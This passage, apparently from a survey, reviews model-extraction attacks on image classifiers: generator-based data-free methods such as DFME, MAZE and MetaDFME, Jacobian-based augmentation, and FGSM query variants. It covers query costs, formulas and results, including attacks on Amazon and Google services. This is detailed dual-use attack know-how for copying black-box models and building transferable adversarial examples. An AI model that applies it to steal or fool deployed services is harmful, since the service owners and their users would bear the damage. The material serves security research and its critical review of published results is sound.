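Adjusting the substitute is ordinary training, because the target's answers are fixed numbers and the attacker owns everything else. Adjusting the generator is harder. The attacker needs to know how the loss changes with the generator's weights θ, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

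The second factor describes how the image *x* changes with the generator's weights, and the attacker can compute it. The first describes how the loss changes with the image. That depends partly on the target, whose weights are secret.

The attacker can estimate the first factor by nudging the image and querying the target again. Truong and colleagues move a small distance ε, 0.001 in their experiments, in each of *m* random directions *u*, and average the results:

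$$\hat\nabla_x\mathcal L=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\mathcal L(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

Here *d* is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the loss rises by 3 per unit of the first and 4 per unit of the second. Changing only the first pixel gives the estimate (6, 0), and changing only the second gives (0, 8). Their average is (3, 4), the true gradient. Each estimate is crude on its own but still points in a direction that increases the loss.

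This is a finite-difference method, though Truong and colleagues call it "forward differences" and use "finite differences" for an alternative they reject because it needs more queries. Changing each value of a CIFAR-10 image separately would take 3,073 queries per image. Estimating the gradient for the generator's weights directly would take even more, because there are millions of them. Changing the image along *m* random directions takes *m* + 1 queries, one for the original image and one for each direction.

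In each round, the attacker updates the generator *n*<sub>G</sub> times and the substitute *n*<sub>S</sub> times, using a batch of *B* images for each update. The cost of a round is

$$B\,\big[n_G(m+1)+n_S\big].$$

Each round of DFME consists of one generator update, which uses a single random direction, and five substitute updates. With batches of 256, a round requires 256 × (2 + 5) = 1,792 queries, so a budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,000 rounds.

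Surprisingly, estimating the gradient along one direction in a 3,072-dimensional input space is enough to train the generator. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction and 20 million with ten. When they reversed the estimated gradient at random half the time, accuracy never exceeded 20%. The generator can apparently learn from very inaccurate gradients as long as they point in a direction that increases its objective.

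### What the early attacks cost

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, developed nearly the same attack at the same time. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ten directions, so with batches of 128 each round used 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries. Training the generator took more than two thirds of these, compared with two sevenths in DFME. MAZE also retrains the substitute on stored queries and answers, which needs no extra queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average. To measure how much estimating gradients reduced accuracy, Kariyappa and colleagues reran the attack with the target's true gradients. The copies were 3.8% more accurate on average at reduced query budgets, but the difference was negligible at 30 million queries.

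Both attacks need soft labels. A nudge of 0.001 almost never changes a hard label, so comparing hard labels gives no information about the target's gradient. Other attacks instead use the substitute's gradients, which require no queries but are only useful if the substitute already resembles the target.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, trained a substitute for crafting adversarial examples and measured how often those examples also fooled the target. Their generator has a separate branch for each class, and an extra loss term penalises it when an image meant to be, for example, a "seven" is not classified as one. The substitute does this classifying because using the target would require its gradient. On MNIST, adversarial examples made with one standard method fooled the target 96.36% of the time when the attacker had received probabilities and 64.61% when the attacker had received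 only labels. The attacker could query without limit until training converged. The decision to stop training also relied on the substitute's accuracy, which an attacker without real test images could not measure.

*ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) alternates between training the substitute and synthesizing a new set of images from it. Its better version has no generator network. The attacker picks a random vector of class probabilities, starts from a noise image and adjusts the pixels until the substitute's output matches the vector. On CIFAR-10, this produced a copy with 84.60% accuracy, compared with 33.44% for the version with a generator. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the generator had collapsed, producing images with too little variety.

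The ES Attack synthesizes its data without using queries, but it is by far the most expensive attack in the group. Yuan and colleagues put the total at about 750 million queries for CIFAR-10, or $187,500 at Amazon's prices, and 120 million for each of the easier datasets. The CIFAR-10 attack ran for 1,500 rounds with ten training passes each, or about 50,000 queries per pass. The attacker probably has to query the images again on every pass because random shifts, flips and noise keep changing them.

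*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) describes an attack that uses 8.1 million hard-label queries, compared with 4 billion for an earlier hard-label method. The attack first trains the generator to imitate either images unrelated to the target's task or computer-drawn shapes on a plain background, so that it doesn't start from noise. It also adds a loss term, computed on the substitute, that encourages each batch to cover all classes evenly. This matters more with hard labels because each one gives only a single class.

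| Attack | Answers used | Gradient for making images | Queries on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of copy (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Soft | Target's, estimated | 20 million | 88.1% (95.5%) |
| MAZE | Soft | Target's, estimated | 30 million | 89.85% (92.26%) |
| DaST | Soft or hard | Substitute's | No budget set | Measured by transferability |
| ES Attack | Soft | Substitute's | About 750 million | 84.60% (91.12%) |
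| Sanyal and colleagues | Hard | Substitute's, plus an image prior | 8.1 million | Comparable to DFME and MAZE |

The high scores have been hard to reproduce. Truong and colleagues got only 45.6% from their own version of MAZE at 20 million queries, after the MAZE team declined to share its code. They reported 89.9% for their own method, DFME, at 30 million queries, but *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reports only 59.09% from a rerun with the same budget. One possible reason for the gap is that Nguyen and colleagues did not rescale the target's pixel values to match the generator's output range, since a real attacker would rarely know what range the target expects. Truong and colleagues also warned that accuracy seemed sensitive to training settings, and their budgets leave out the queries spent on tuning them.

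Results on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, are weaker evidence for generators than those on CIFAR-10. DFME reached 95.2% accuracy on SVHN with 2 million queries, but Truong and colleagues got 84.1% with random noise alone. On CIFAR-10, noise gave only chance-level accuracy (10.0%), so nearly all of DFME's accuracy on that dataset came from the generator.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

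Most recent attacks that train a generator from scratch no longer estimate the target's gradient. DisGUIDE, a 2023 attack by Jonathan Rosenthal and colleagues, trains two or more substitutes and rewards the generator for producing images on which they disagree. If two substitutes give different answers, at least one must differ from the target. The attacker can find such images offline and then query the target once for each.

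MetaDFME, Nguyen and colleagues' attack, builds on this and has the best recent results for generators trained from scratch. With hard labels and 10 million queries, its copies reached 85.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on the harder, 100-class CIFAR-100, compared with 95.55% and 77.28% for the targets. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 2 million queries to reach 75%.

MetaDFME addresses swings in the substitute's accuracy on real data, which occur because every generator update changes the images the substitute learns from. Final scores don't show these swings. In one DisGUIDE run, accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker with no real images can't measure the swings, so the substitute's quality depends partly on when the query budget runs out. MetaDFME keeps a generator that changes slowly. In each round, the attacker copies this generator, adapts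 the copy for two steps to increase disagreement, and uses the adapted copy to make the queries. The attacker then moves the original part of the way towards the adapted copy, so successive batches should differ less.

Final accuracy somewhat overstates MetaDFME's improvement over DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10. MetaDFME finished 3.4 percentage points ahead, but its average lead over the last quarter of the budget was 2.0 points (82.95% against 80.94%). On CIFAR-100, the average lead was about nine points, a much clearer advantage.

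An attacker with a pretrained generator can use far fewer queries. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, with the names of the target's classes. They reported about 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 hard-label queries, but their substitute had already reached 80.6% before the first query. Nearly all of its accuracy came from Stable Diffusion's images and the class names in the prompts, so this is mostly a way to train a classifier without the target. Queries helped more with soft labels, which raised accuracy to 88.8%.

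*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) also uses Stable Diffusion but searches its space of possible images for ones on which the target is most uncertain. It then queries a cluster of similar images around each one. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, it reports 58.3% agreement after 2,000 queries, 79.4% after 10,000 and 88.5% after 100,000. With hard labels, the figures are 41.5%, 68.9% and 83.1%.

In Thesia and Suthar's comparison, this attack leads on CIFAR-10 at 2,000 and 10,000 queries but falls slightly behind others at 100,000. There are reasons to be cautious about all of these figures. The search maximises the entropy of the target's answer, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, but a hard label always has zero entropy. The published algorithm doesn't specify what guides the search in that case. The baseline results are also odd. Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% agreement for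 DFME after 100,000 hard-label queries, though DFME needs soft labels and would complete only 55 rounds on that budget with its original settings. They also report 25.1% for DFME after 2,000 queries, whereas Shi and colleagues found that it was still near chance after 5,000.

### Do generated images belong with noise?

Adaptation to the target model is not enough reason alone to remove trained generators from the synthetic class. The main objection to grouping generated images with uniform noise is that the images adapt to the target and noise does not. But line search also adapts, and Pal and colleagues still class it as synthetic.

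Random noise and queries from trained generators are worth reporting separately because their results can differ widely. Kariyappa and colleagues compared noise with MAZE on the same CIFAR-10 target, giving the attacker no data in either case. Noise produced a copy with 10.00% accuracy, and MAZE produced one with 89.85%. A poor result for random pixels is therefore weak evidence about synthetic queries in general. The query patterns also differ, which could affect detection, because DFME and MAZE send near-duplicates of the same image to estimate gradients and uniform sampling does not.

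Surveys define "data-free" differently, so the term doesn't settle the classification. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) requires only that the attacker has no in-distribution data, meaning data like the target's own. Zhao and colleagues require that the attacker has no real data at all, which would exclude an attack that starts from unrelated photographs. Attacks that use Stable Diffusion are harder to classify because the attacker needs no photographs, but the generator was trained on an enormous number of them, many of which presumably showed the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10.

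The generator's training data is a better guide to an attack's class. DFME and MAZE are synthetic because their generators start from random weights. Kariyappa and colleagues also tested a version of MAZE that depends on problem-domain data. It trains the generator with about 100 of the target's training images, which cut the number of queries by a factor of 2 to 24. The attack by Sanyal and colleagues is synthetic when its generator learns from drawn shapes, but relies on non-problem-domain data when the generator learns from unrelated photographs.

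## Jacobian-based augmentation of problem-domain samples

Generator attacks need millions of queries largely because the attacker starts without any real images. Even a hundred real samples let the attacker start much closer to the relevant inputs. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, copied classifiers of handwritten digits using a few thousand hard labels. They first tried querying with Gaussian noise, but the substitute models failed to learn from it. They then started with 100 or 150 real digits and queried slightly altered versions of them.

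Papernot and colleagues called the technique Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. Other papers often date it to 2017, when it appeared at a conference. Papernot and colleagues wanted the copy only for building adversarial examples that would also fool the target. They did not design the queries to maximize the copy's accuracy, so its accuracy is a poor measure of whether the attack worked.

### The algorithm

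The attacker sees only hard labels and knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data. The attack works like this:

1. Collect a small set of seed samples, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute. For images this is usually a convolutional network.
3. Query the target for the label of every sample that doesn't have one yet.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labelled samples.
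5. For each sample, add a copy shifted along the substitute's gradient.
6. Return to step 3 and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

The shift in step 5 uses the Jacobian, the table of all partial derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its inputs. For a substitute *F* with class probabilities *F*<sub>j</sub> and an image with pixels *x*<sub>i</sub>,

$$J_F(x)=\left[\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right]_{ij}$$

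A digit classifier has ten outputs and 784 pixels, so its Jacobian has 7,840 entries. The attacker uses only the 784 that belong to the class the target assigned to the image, written *Õ*(*x*), and keeps only their signs:

$$x' = x+\lambda\cdot\operatorname{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\big)$$

The step size λ is 0.1 in most of the experiments, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so each pixel becomes brighter or darker by a tenth of the full range unless its derivative is zero. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the substitute needs the most examples in the directions in which its output varies.

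Each new sample requires one query to obtain its label. The target does not need gradients, and Papernot and colleagues also attacked decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They described their queries as synthetic, though they are adversarial problem-domain (AdvPD) queries in the three-class scheme.

### Doubling and reservoir sampling

Each round doubles the number of samples, so *n* seeds become *n*·2^ρ samples after ρ rounds. The attacker queries each sample once. With 100 seeds, six rounds give 6,400 samples, of which 6,300 are altered images, and ten rounds give 102,400.

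Papernot and colleagues give the figure of 6,400 for an experiment in which one substitute started from 100 seeds and the other from 150. That figure matches only the first substitute, since six doublings of 150 make 9,600. A tutorial for this attack in the open-source library CleverHans, *mnist_blackbox.py*, also starts from 150 seeds and runs six rounds of training, but it skips the augmentation after the last round and so stops at 4,800. For traffic signs, six doublings of the 1,000 seeds in the original experiment would make 64,000 samples, more than the 35,000 images used to train the target.

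Many of these samples may be duplicates, because old samples stay in the set and the attacker shifts them again in every round. If the retrained substitute gives a seed the same gradient signs as before, the new copy is identical to the previous one. If the signs never changed, six rounds would produce 64 samples per seed but only seven distinct images. Retraining from scratch makes this extreme case unlikely. However, in a two-dimensional example with fast-gradient steps, Juuti and colleagues found that new points began to overlap when the substitute changed too little between rounds.

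Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a companion paper, limited the growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a random sample from a list in a single pass. The first σ rounds double the set as usual. After that, only κ randomly chosen samples per round get a shifted copy, which brings the total number of queries to

$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma}+\kappa(\rho-\sigma)$$

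With *n* = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ρ = 6, the attacker makes 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries instead of 6,400. With ten rounds, the attacker makes 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

To draw the sample, the attacker fills κ places with the first κ items on the list. For each later item, numbered *i* counting from zero, the attacker draws a random integer from 0 to *i*. If the integer is below κ, the item replaces the one in that place. Each of the *N* items has a κ/*N* chance of selection. Both Papernot papers give this chance as 1/*N*, which is correct only when κ is 1. In the example, half of the 800 samples get a copy in the fourth round, a third of 1,200 in the fifth and a quarter of 1,600 in the sixth. Reservoir sampling is meant for lists of unknown length, but the attacker knows how many samples there are, so an ordinary random draw would work equally well.

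### The direction of the step

Published descriptions differ on which way the samples move. Papernot and colleagues' formula adds the gradient of the assigned class's probability, which makes the substitute more confident in the label the target has just given. Juuti and colleagues write the same step with the gradient of the classification loss and call it identical to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes the model less confident.

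With cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, these two steps are exact opposites. The loss for the assigned class *c* is −ln *F*<sub>c</sub>, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{1}{F_c}\cdot\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Since *F*<sub>c</sub> is positive, the two derivatives have opposite signs for every pixel.

For example, suppose a substitute has two input features and outputs the probability of "yes" as *F* = σ(*w*·*x*), where σ is the logistic function and *w* = (2, −1). The target has labelled the sample *x* = (0.5, 0.2) "yes". Increasing the first feature raises *F* and increasing the second lowers it, so the signs are (+1, −1). With λ = 0.1, the two formulas give:

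| Step | New sample | *w*·*x* | Confidence in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Printed formula | (0.6, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| FGSM | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The printed formula moves the sample deeper into the class, while FGSM moves it towards the decision boundary, where the label is more likely to change. The directions reverse when the substitute disagrees with the target about a sample. If the substitute had predicted "no" here, the printed formula would have moved the sample towards the substitute's boundary.

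The original experiments probably used the printed sign. It appears in both Papernot papers, and the CleverHans tutorial sets λ to +0.1 and uses FGSM only after training, to build the adversarial examples. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) also take the formula as printed in their review of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. They write that it resembles FGSM but is meant to create samples that the model classifies with high confidence. Wang and Ding's implementation in *Adversarial Box* also adds the step as printed, but the line of code carries the comment "#???", which suggests that someone doubted it.

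The opposite sign better fits the method's stated purpose, since Papernot and colleagues wanted the substitute to learn the target's decision boundaries. When they adapted the method to support vector machines in the companion paper, they subtracted the assigned class's weights instead of adding them, and explained that this finds samples near the boundary. Two attacks with the same name may therefore query opposite sides of each seed, so comparing their scores requires checking the code.

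A refinement in the companion paper uses both directions. Papernot and colleagues reverse the sign of λ after every τ rounds:

$$\lambda_\rho=\lambda\cdot(-1)^{\lfloor \rho/\tau\rfloor}$$

With τ = 3, the first three rounds use +0.1, the next three use −0.1, and so on. The table shows how often a neural-network substitute matched the target's labels on the MNIST test set after nine rounds, starting from 100 seeds.

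| Target | Fixed sign | Sign reversed every three rounds | Reversed, with reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.01% | 89.28% | 82.90% |
| Logistic regression | 82.17% | 89.16% | 83.33% |
| Support vector machine | 79.68% | 83.79% | 77.22% |
| Decision tree | 62.75% | 61.10% | 48.62% |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.83% | 85.67% | 82.46% |

Reversing the sign helped against every target except the decision tree. Adding reservoir sampling lost most of the gain, and against the support vector machine and the decision tree the combination did worse than the original method. But by the formulas above, nine rounds take only 3,200 queries with reservoir sampling, compared with 51,200 without it.

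Papernot and colleagues suggest that reversal helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the valid range, so the attacker has to clip them. This is plausible for handwritten digits, which are mostly black. A black pixel can't get any darker, so a step that would darken it does nothing, while the reversed step brightens it. The derivation above suggests that reversal may also help because the reversed rounds move samples towards the boundary, as FGSM does. The experiment compares only a constant positive step with an alternating one, so it can't separate the two explanations or show how well a constant negative step would have done.

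### The saliency map attack and the name JSMA

JSMA stands for Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, which is a different algorithm. It comes from an earlier paper by Papernot and colleagues, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, and it makes an adversarial example by changing a few pixels a lot. The attacker chooses a wrong class *t* and scores each pixel *i* by how much brightening it would help:

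$$S(x,t)[i]=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}<0 \text{ or } \displaystyle\sum_{j\ne t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}>0\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j\ne t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the output for *t* or raise the combined output for the other classes. When the outputs are probabilities, these two conditions are the same because the outputs sum to 1. Any increase for *t* is matched by an equal decrease across the other classes, so a nonzero score is the square of ∂*F*<sub>t</sub>/∂*x*<sub>i</sub>. The second condition matters only for versions of the attack that use the raw class scores.

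The attacker brightens the highest-scoring pixels, recalculates the scores and repeats until the model predicts *t*. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, the algorithm scores pixels in pairs and needs to change only about 4% of the pixels to fool a digit classifier. Augmentation, by contrast, shifts nearly every pixel by the same small amount, has no target class and does not check whether the prediction has changed.

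Jacobian-based augmentation and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) are easy to confuse because Papernot and colleagues used both in the same paper. They used augmentation to make queries for training the substitute, then tested JSMA and FGSM as ways to build adversarial examples from it. JSMA had to change more pixels to fool the target than to fool the substitute. With about 7% of the pixels changed, 14.70% of the adversarial examples fooled the target on average, and with about 29% changed, 55.53% did. The CleverHans software has separate tutorials for JSMA and the substitute attack.

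The query strategy that Pal and colleagues call JSMA is almost certainly Jacobian-based augmentation, since they cite the paper on substitute training for it. They give update rules for their fast-gradient attacks but not for JSMA, so the direction of its step is unclear. They list JSMA separately from non-targeted FGSM and report different scores for the two. This would make sense if their JSMA follows the printed sign, though random variation between training runs could also explain the difference in scores.

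### Results against commercial services

MetaMind was an online service that trained classifiers automatically and returned only labels. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and received a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They never saw its architecture or training procedure. They then attacked it with two substitute models, one started from 150 MNIST test images and the other from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

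| | Seeds from the test set | Seeds drawn by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with seeds alone | 24.86% | 18.70% |
| Accuracy after three rounds | 74.86% | 36.87% |
| Accuracy after six rounds | 81.20% | 67.00% |
| Transferability | 84.24% | 78.72% |

Both substitutes are too inaccurate to be useful copies of the target, since a simple logistic regression classifies about 92% of these digits correctly. But Papernot and colleagues wanted them for crafting adversarial examples, and the target misclassified about four out of five of the examples in the last row. These were made using FGSM, with every pixel shifted by 0.3. The substitute trained from hand-drawn digits was 14 percentage points less accurate than the other, but its transferability was only 5.5 points lower. The attack therefore didn't depend on having seeds from the same dataset as the target's training data.

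The transferability figures include the roughly 5% of digits that MetaMind's classifier would have misread anyway. They also depend heavily on how much the attack changes each pixel. Against a target that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, transferability rose from 22.35% to 85.22% when the change per pixel increased from 0.25 to 0.5.

The step size λ used for the queries can affect transferability without changing accuracy much. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 changed the substitute's accuracy by at most 3%, but it cut transferability from 22.35% to 10.82% when the adversarial examples shifted each pixel by 0.25.

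Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transferability are not strongly correlated, because a traffic-sign substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71.42%. But this comparison covers only three models, with different architectures. Their experiment with nine architectures trained on digits suggests a strong correlation, of about 0.88. The three least accurate substitutes also had the three lowest transferability scores, at 43% to 54%, compared with 61% to 76% for the rest. An attacker who wants adversarial examples can use an inaccurate copy, but a more accurate one may still help.

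Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services. Their substitute was either a neural network or a logistic regression. The table shows how many of the resulting adversarial examples each service misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, regression | Google, network | Google, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
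| 2,000, with sign reversal and reservoir sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

With a regression substitute, 800 queries worked almost as well as 6,400. Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, which helps explain why such a simple substitute did so well. Logistic regressions are also easier to fool than deep networks, so these scores are weak evidence of how the attack would perform on harder targets.

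A substitute can be more useful to the attacker than the target's own gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained a target to resist FGSM by including adversarial examples with shifts of 0.15 in its training data, then attacked it with shifts of 0.4. The target misclassified 43.29% of the adversarial examples built from its own gradients and 71.25% of those built from a substitute. Their explanation is that this training hides the target's useful gradients without removing the weakness, while the substitute's gradients remain useful. The advantage disappeared when they trained the target on shifts of 0.3. The substitute's examples then succeeded only 10.30% of the time, compared with 29.56% for those built from the target's own gradients.

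### A longer run with more queries

Juuti and colleagues later ran the attack with a much larger budget and ten seeds per class. They measured agreement with the target as a macro-averaged F-score, which was 95.1% on MNIST after 102,400 queries but only 16.9% on traffic signs after 110,880.

The traffic-sign result is far below the 71.42% accuracy that Papernot and colleagues reported. They measured plain accuracy and used more seeds (1,000 compared with 430), which they took from the test set. The dataset contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, and Juuti and colleagues point out that the original experiment did not prevent photographs of the same sign from appearing in both the seeds and the test images. The 71.42% may therefore partly reflect signs that the substitute had already seen.

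High agreement did not bring high transferability in these runs. Juuti and colleagues built adversarial examples to make the target predict a particular wrong class. These worked 10.6% of the time on MNIST, where the copy agreed with the target almost everywhere, and 41.1% of the time on traffic signs, where it rarely did. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the comparison shows that an agreement score from one task is a poor guide to transferability on another.

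Some of the original method's weakness came from training rather than from the queries. Papernot and colleagues trained each substitute for only ten passes over the data at a fixed learning rate. Juuti and colleagues instead chose the learning rate and number of passes by cross-validation, testing each setting on seeds held out from training. Without any altered images, this raised agreement from 40.0% to 82.9% on MNIST and from 4.8% to 32.0% on traffic signs. For traffic signs, training this way on 430 seeds produced a better copy than the original attack did with more than 110,000 queries.

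## Fast-gradient variants for perturbing problem-domain samples

Besides improving the training settings of the original attack, Juuti and colleagues tried other ways of altering the seed samples, all but one of which use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM as a way to make a classifier err with little computation.

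For a model *F*, an input *x* with label *c* and a loss 𝓛 that grows as the model becomes less confident in *c*, one step of FGSM is

$$x' = x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(F(x),c)\big)$$

where ε is the step size. Suppose *x* = (0.4, 0.6), the gradient of the loss is (0.2, −3) and ε = 0.1. The attacker keeps only the signs, (+1, −1), and moves each feature by 0.1, which gives (0.5, 0.5). The second feature affects the loss 15 times as strongly as the first, but both move equally far. If the loss were exactly linear, it would rise by 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.32. No other change that keeps each feature within 0.1 of its old value would raise it more.

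In an image, hundreds or thousands of such small contributions add up. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of handwritten digits. Random noise of the same size causes far fewer errors because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel out.

An extraction attacker perturbs a sample using the substitute's gradient, then uses the target's label for the perturbed sample to correct the substitute. If the target still labels the image "stop sign" when the substitute has become less confident in that label, the substitute's boundary is probably too close to the original sample. If the target's label changes, its boundary lies somewhere between the original and perturbed images.

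### Four query strategies

Juuti and colleagues compared four versions, which differ in the direction of the move and the number of steps. The non-targeted version (N) is the formula above, with *c* as the label that the target gave to *x*. The other version (T-RND) picks a random class *r* and moves the sample towards it:

$$x' = x-\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(F(x),r)\big)$$

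The minus sign lowers the loss for *r*, which makes the substitute more likely to predict that class. With only two classes, moving away from one is the same as moving towards the other, so the two versions differ only when there are three or more classes.

Each version can take one step of size ε or *m* steps of size ε/*m*, recomputing the gradient before each step. Juuti and colleagues call the iterated form I-FGSM. The attacker sends only the final sample to the target, so the extra steps require more computing time but no more queries.

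Iteration allows features to move by different amounts. In the same example with five steps of 0.02, if the gradient for the first feature turns negative after two steps, the feature goes up twice and down three times, moving from 0.4 to 0.38. The second feature goes down five times, from 0.6 to 0.5. A single step would have moved both by 0.1.

### Overlapping points and the expansion factor

Non-targeted steps can soon stop producing new points. For example, if a substitute has one input feature and its boundary is at 0.5, the same as the target's, a step of 0.1 moves a sample at 0.45 across the boundary to 0.55. In the next round, the attacker moves this new sample away from its own label, back to 0.45. The original sample is still in the set and moves to 0.55 again. Unless retraining changes the gradient signs, every further query repeats one of these two points. In the two-dimensional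 example from Juuti and colleagues, non-targeted FGSM produced no new points after the first of six steps.

Random target classes spread the points out because the same sample can move towards a different class each time. Iteration spreads them further, since two paths that start in the same direction can end in different places.

Random targets also let the attacker make several new samples from each old one. Each round multiplies the number of samples by an expansion factor *k*, so *n* seeds become *n*·*k*^ρ samples after ρ rounds. A non-targeted step has only one direction per sample, so *k* is 2. With random targets, *k* can be as high as the number of classes. Juuti and colleagues set it to 4, adding three altered copies of every sample per round.

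For 100 seeds, ten rounds of doubling and five rounds of quadrupling both give 102,400 samples, but the attacker with *k* = 4 retrains the substitute half as often. The experiments don't separate the effect of less frequent retraining from the effect of random targets.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

Juuti and colleagues compared the query strategies using hard labels and a step size of 25.5/255. The targets were ten handwritten-digit classifiers (MNIST) with about 98% accuracy and a traffic-sign classifier (GTSRB) with 95%. The attacker again had ten seeds per class (100 digits or 430 signs) and used the same network architecture as the target.

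In the table, agreement is a macro-averaged F-score, and targeted transferability is the share of adversarial examples that made the target model predict a chosen wrong class. "Original" training uses Papernot's settings, and "tuned" training uses the cross-validated ones.

| Training | Queries beyond the seeds | MNIST agreement | MNIST transferability | GTSRB agreement | GTSRB transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
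| Original | None | 40.0% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Tuned | None | 82.9% | 6.5% | 32.0% | 16.9% |
| Original | N FGSM | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Tuned | N FGSM | 96.0% | 28.3% | 39.6% | 59.3% |
| Tuned | N I-FGSM | 95.9% | 27.7% | 45.2% | 51.8% |
| Tuned | T-RND FGSM | 96.8% | 32.9% | 26.1% | 59.5% |
| Tuned | T-RND I-FGSM | 96.7% | 32.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Tuned | COLOR | 88.9% | 6.4% | 63.9% | 9.5% |

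The attacks with extra queries used 102,400 queries in total on MNIST and about 110,000 on GTSRB. The paper gives the GTSRB total as both 110,800 and 110,880, but doubling 430 seeds eight times, or quadrupling them four times, gives 110,080.

Compared with tuned N FGSM, random targets with iteration raised agreement by 0.7 points on MNIST and 11.2 on GTSRB. The MNIST gain is too small to mean much, particularly as Juuti and colleagues don't report the spread across runs for this comparison. Targeted transferability rose more, by 4.3 points on MNIST and 17 on GTSRB.

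Random targets increased agreement on traffic signs only when combined with iteration. With a single step, they lowered agreement by 13.5 points, to below the 32.0% that the attacker got from the seeds alone. Juuti and colleagues nevertheless write that targeted methods increase agreement on this dataset. Iteration isn't reliably better than a single step either. When Pal and colleagues reran these attacks with 100,000 queries, iteration raised the accuracy of the copy made with random targets from 85.07% to 91.11% on traffic signs but lowered it from 68.82% to 59.75% on house numbers.

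The COLOR strategy does not use the substitute model. It makes a greyscale image lighter or darker by a random step, and in a colour image it shifts each colour channel by the same amount across all pixels. On traffic signs, its agreement was 24.3 points higher than N FGSM's, but its targeted transferability was 49.8 points lower. Juuti and colleagues suggest that the traffic-sign photographs differ greatly in contrast, so random colour changes make the attacker's few seeds more like the rest of the data. On MNIST, COLOR was worse than N FGSM on both measures.

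Random colour changes worked better than all four gradient strategies for copying the target's predictions on traffic signs, but gradients helped a great deal in planning targeted attacks. The exact size of that advantage is uncertain because a second comparison in the same paper reports 27.5% transferability for what appears to be the same COLOR attack.

Juuti and colleagues also raised the step size, to 64/255, for their strongest version of T-RND I-FGSM. Targeted transferability rose to 39.3% on MNIST and 84.8% on GTSRB. Agreement rose to 97.9% on MNIST but fell to 47.6% on GTSRB, so the best step size for transferability can be a poor choice for agreement.

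### Training settings, seeds and queries

On traffic signs, better training raised agreement more than better gradient queries did. With N FGSM queries in both cases, tuned training raised agreement from 16.9% to 39.6%, a gain of 22.7 points. Switching to T-RND I-FGSM added another 11.2 points. Juuti and colleagues report an improvement of up to 46 points over earlier attacks, about half of which came from the training. That figure is the difference between Papernot's attack and COLOR with tuned training.

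On MNIST, tuning the training settings raised agreement by 42.9 points when the attacker had only the seeds, but by only 0.9 points after 102,400 queries. For agreement, then, enough queries made up for poor settings. Transferability still depended on tuning, which raised it from 10.6% to 28.3%. Juuti and colleagues attribute the continued improvement in later rounds to dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting.

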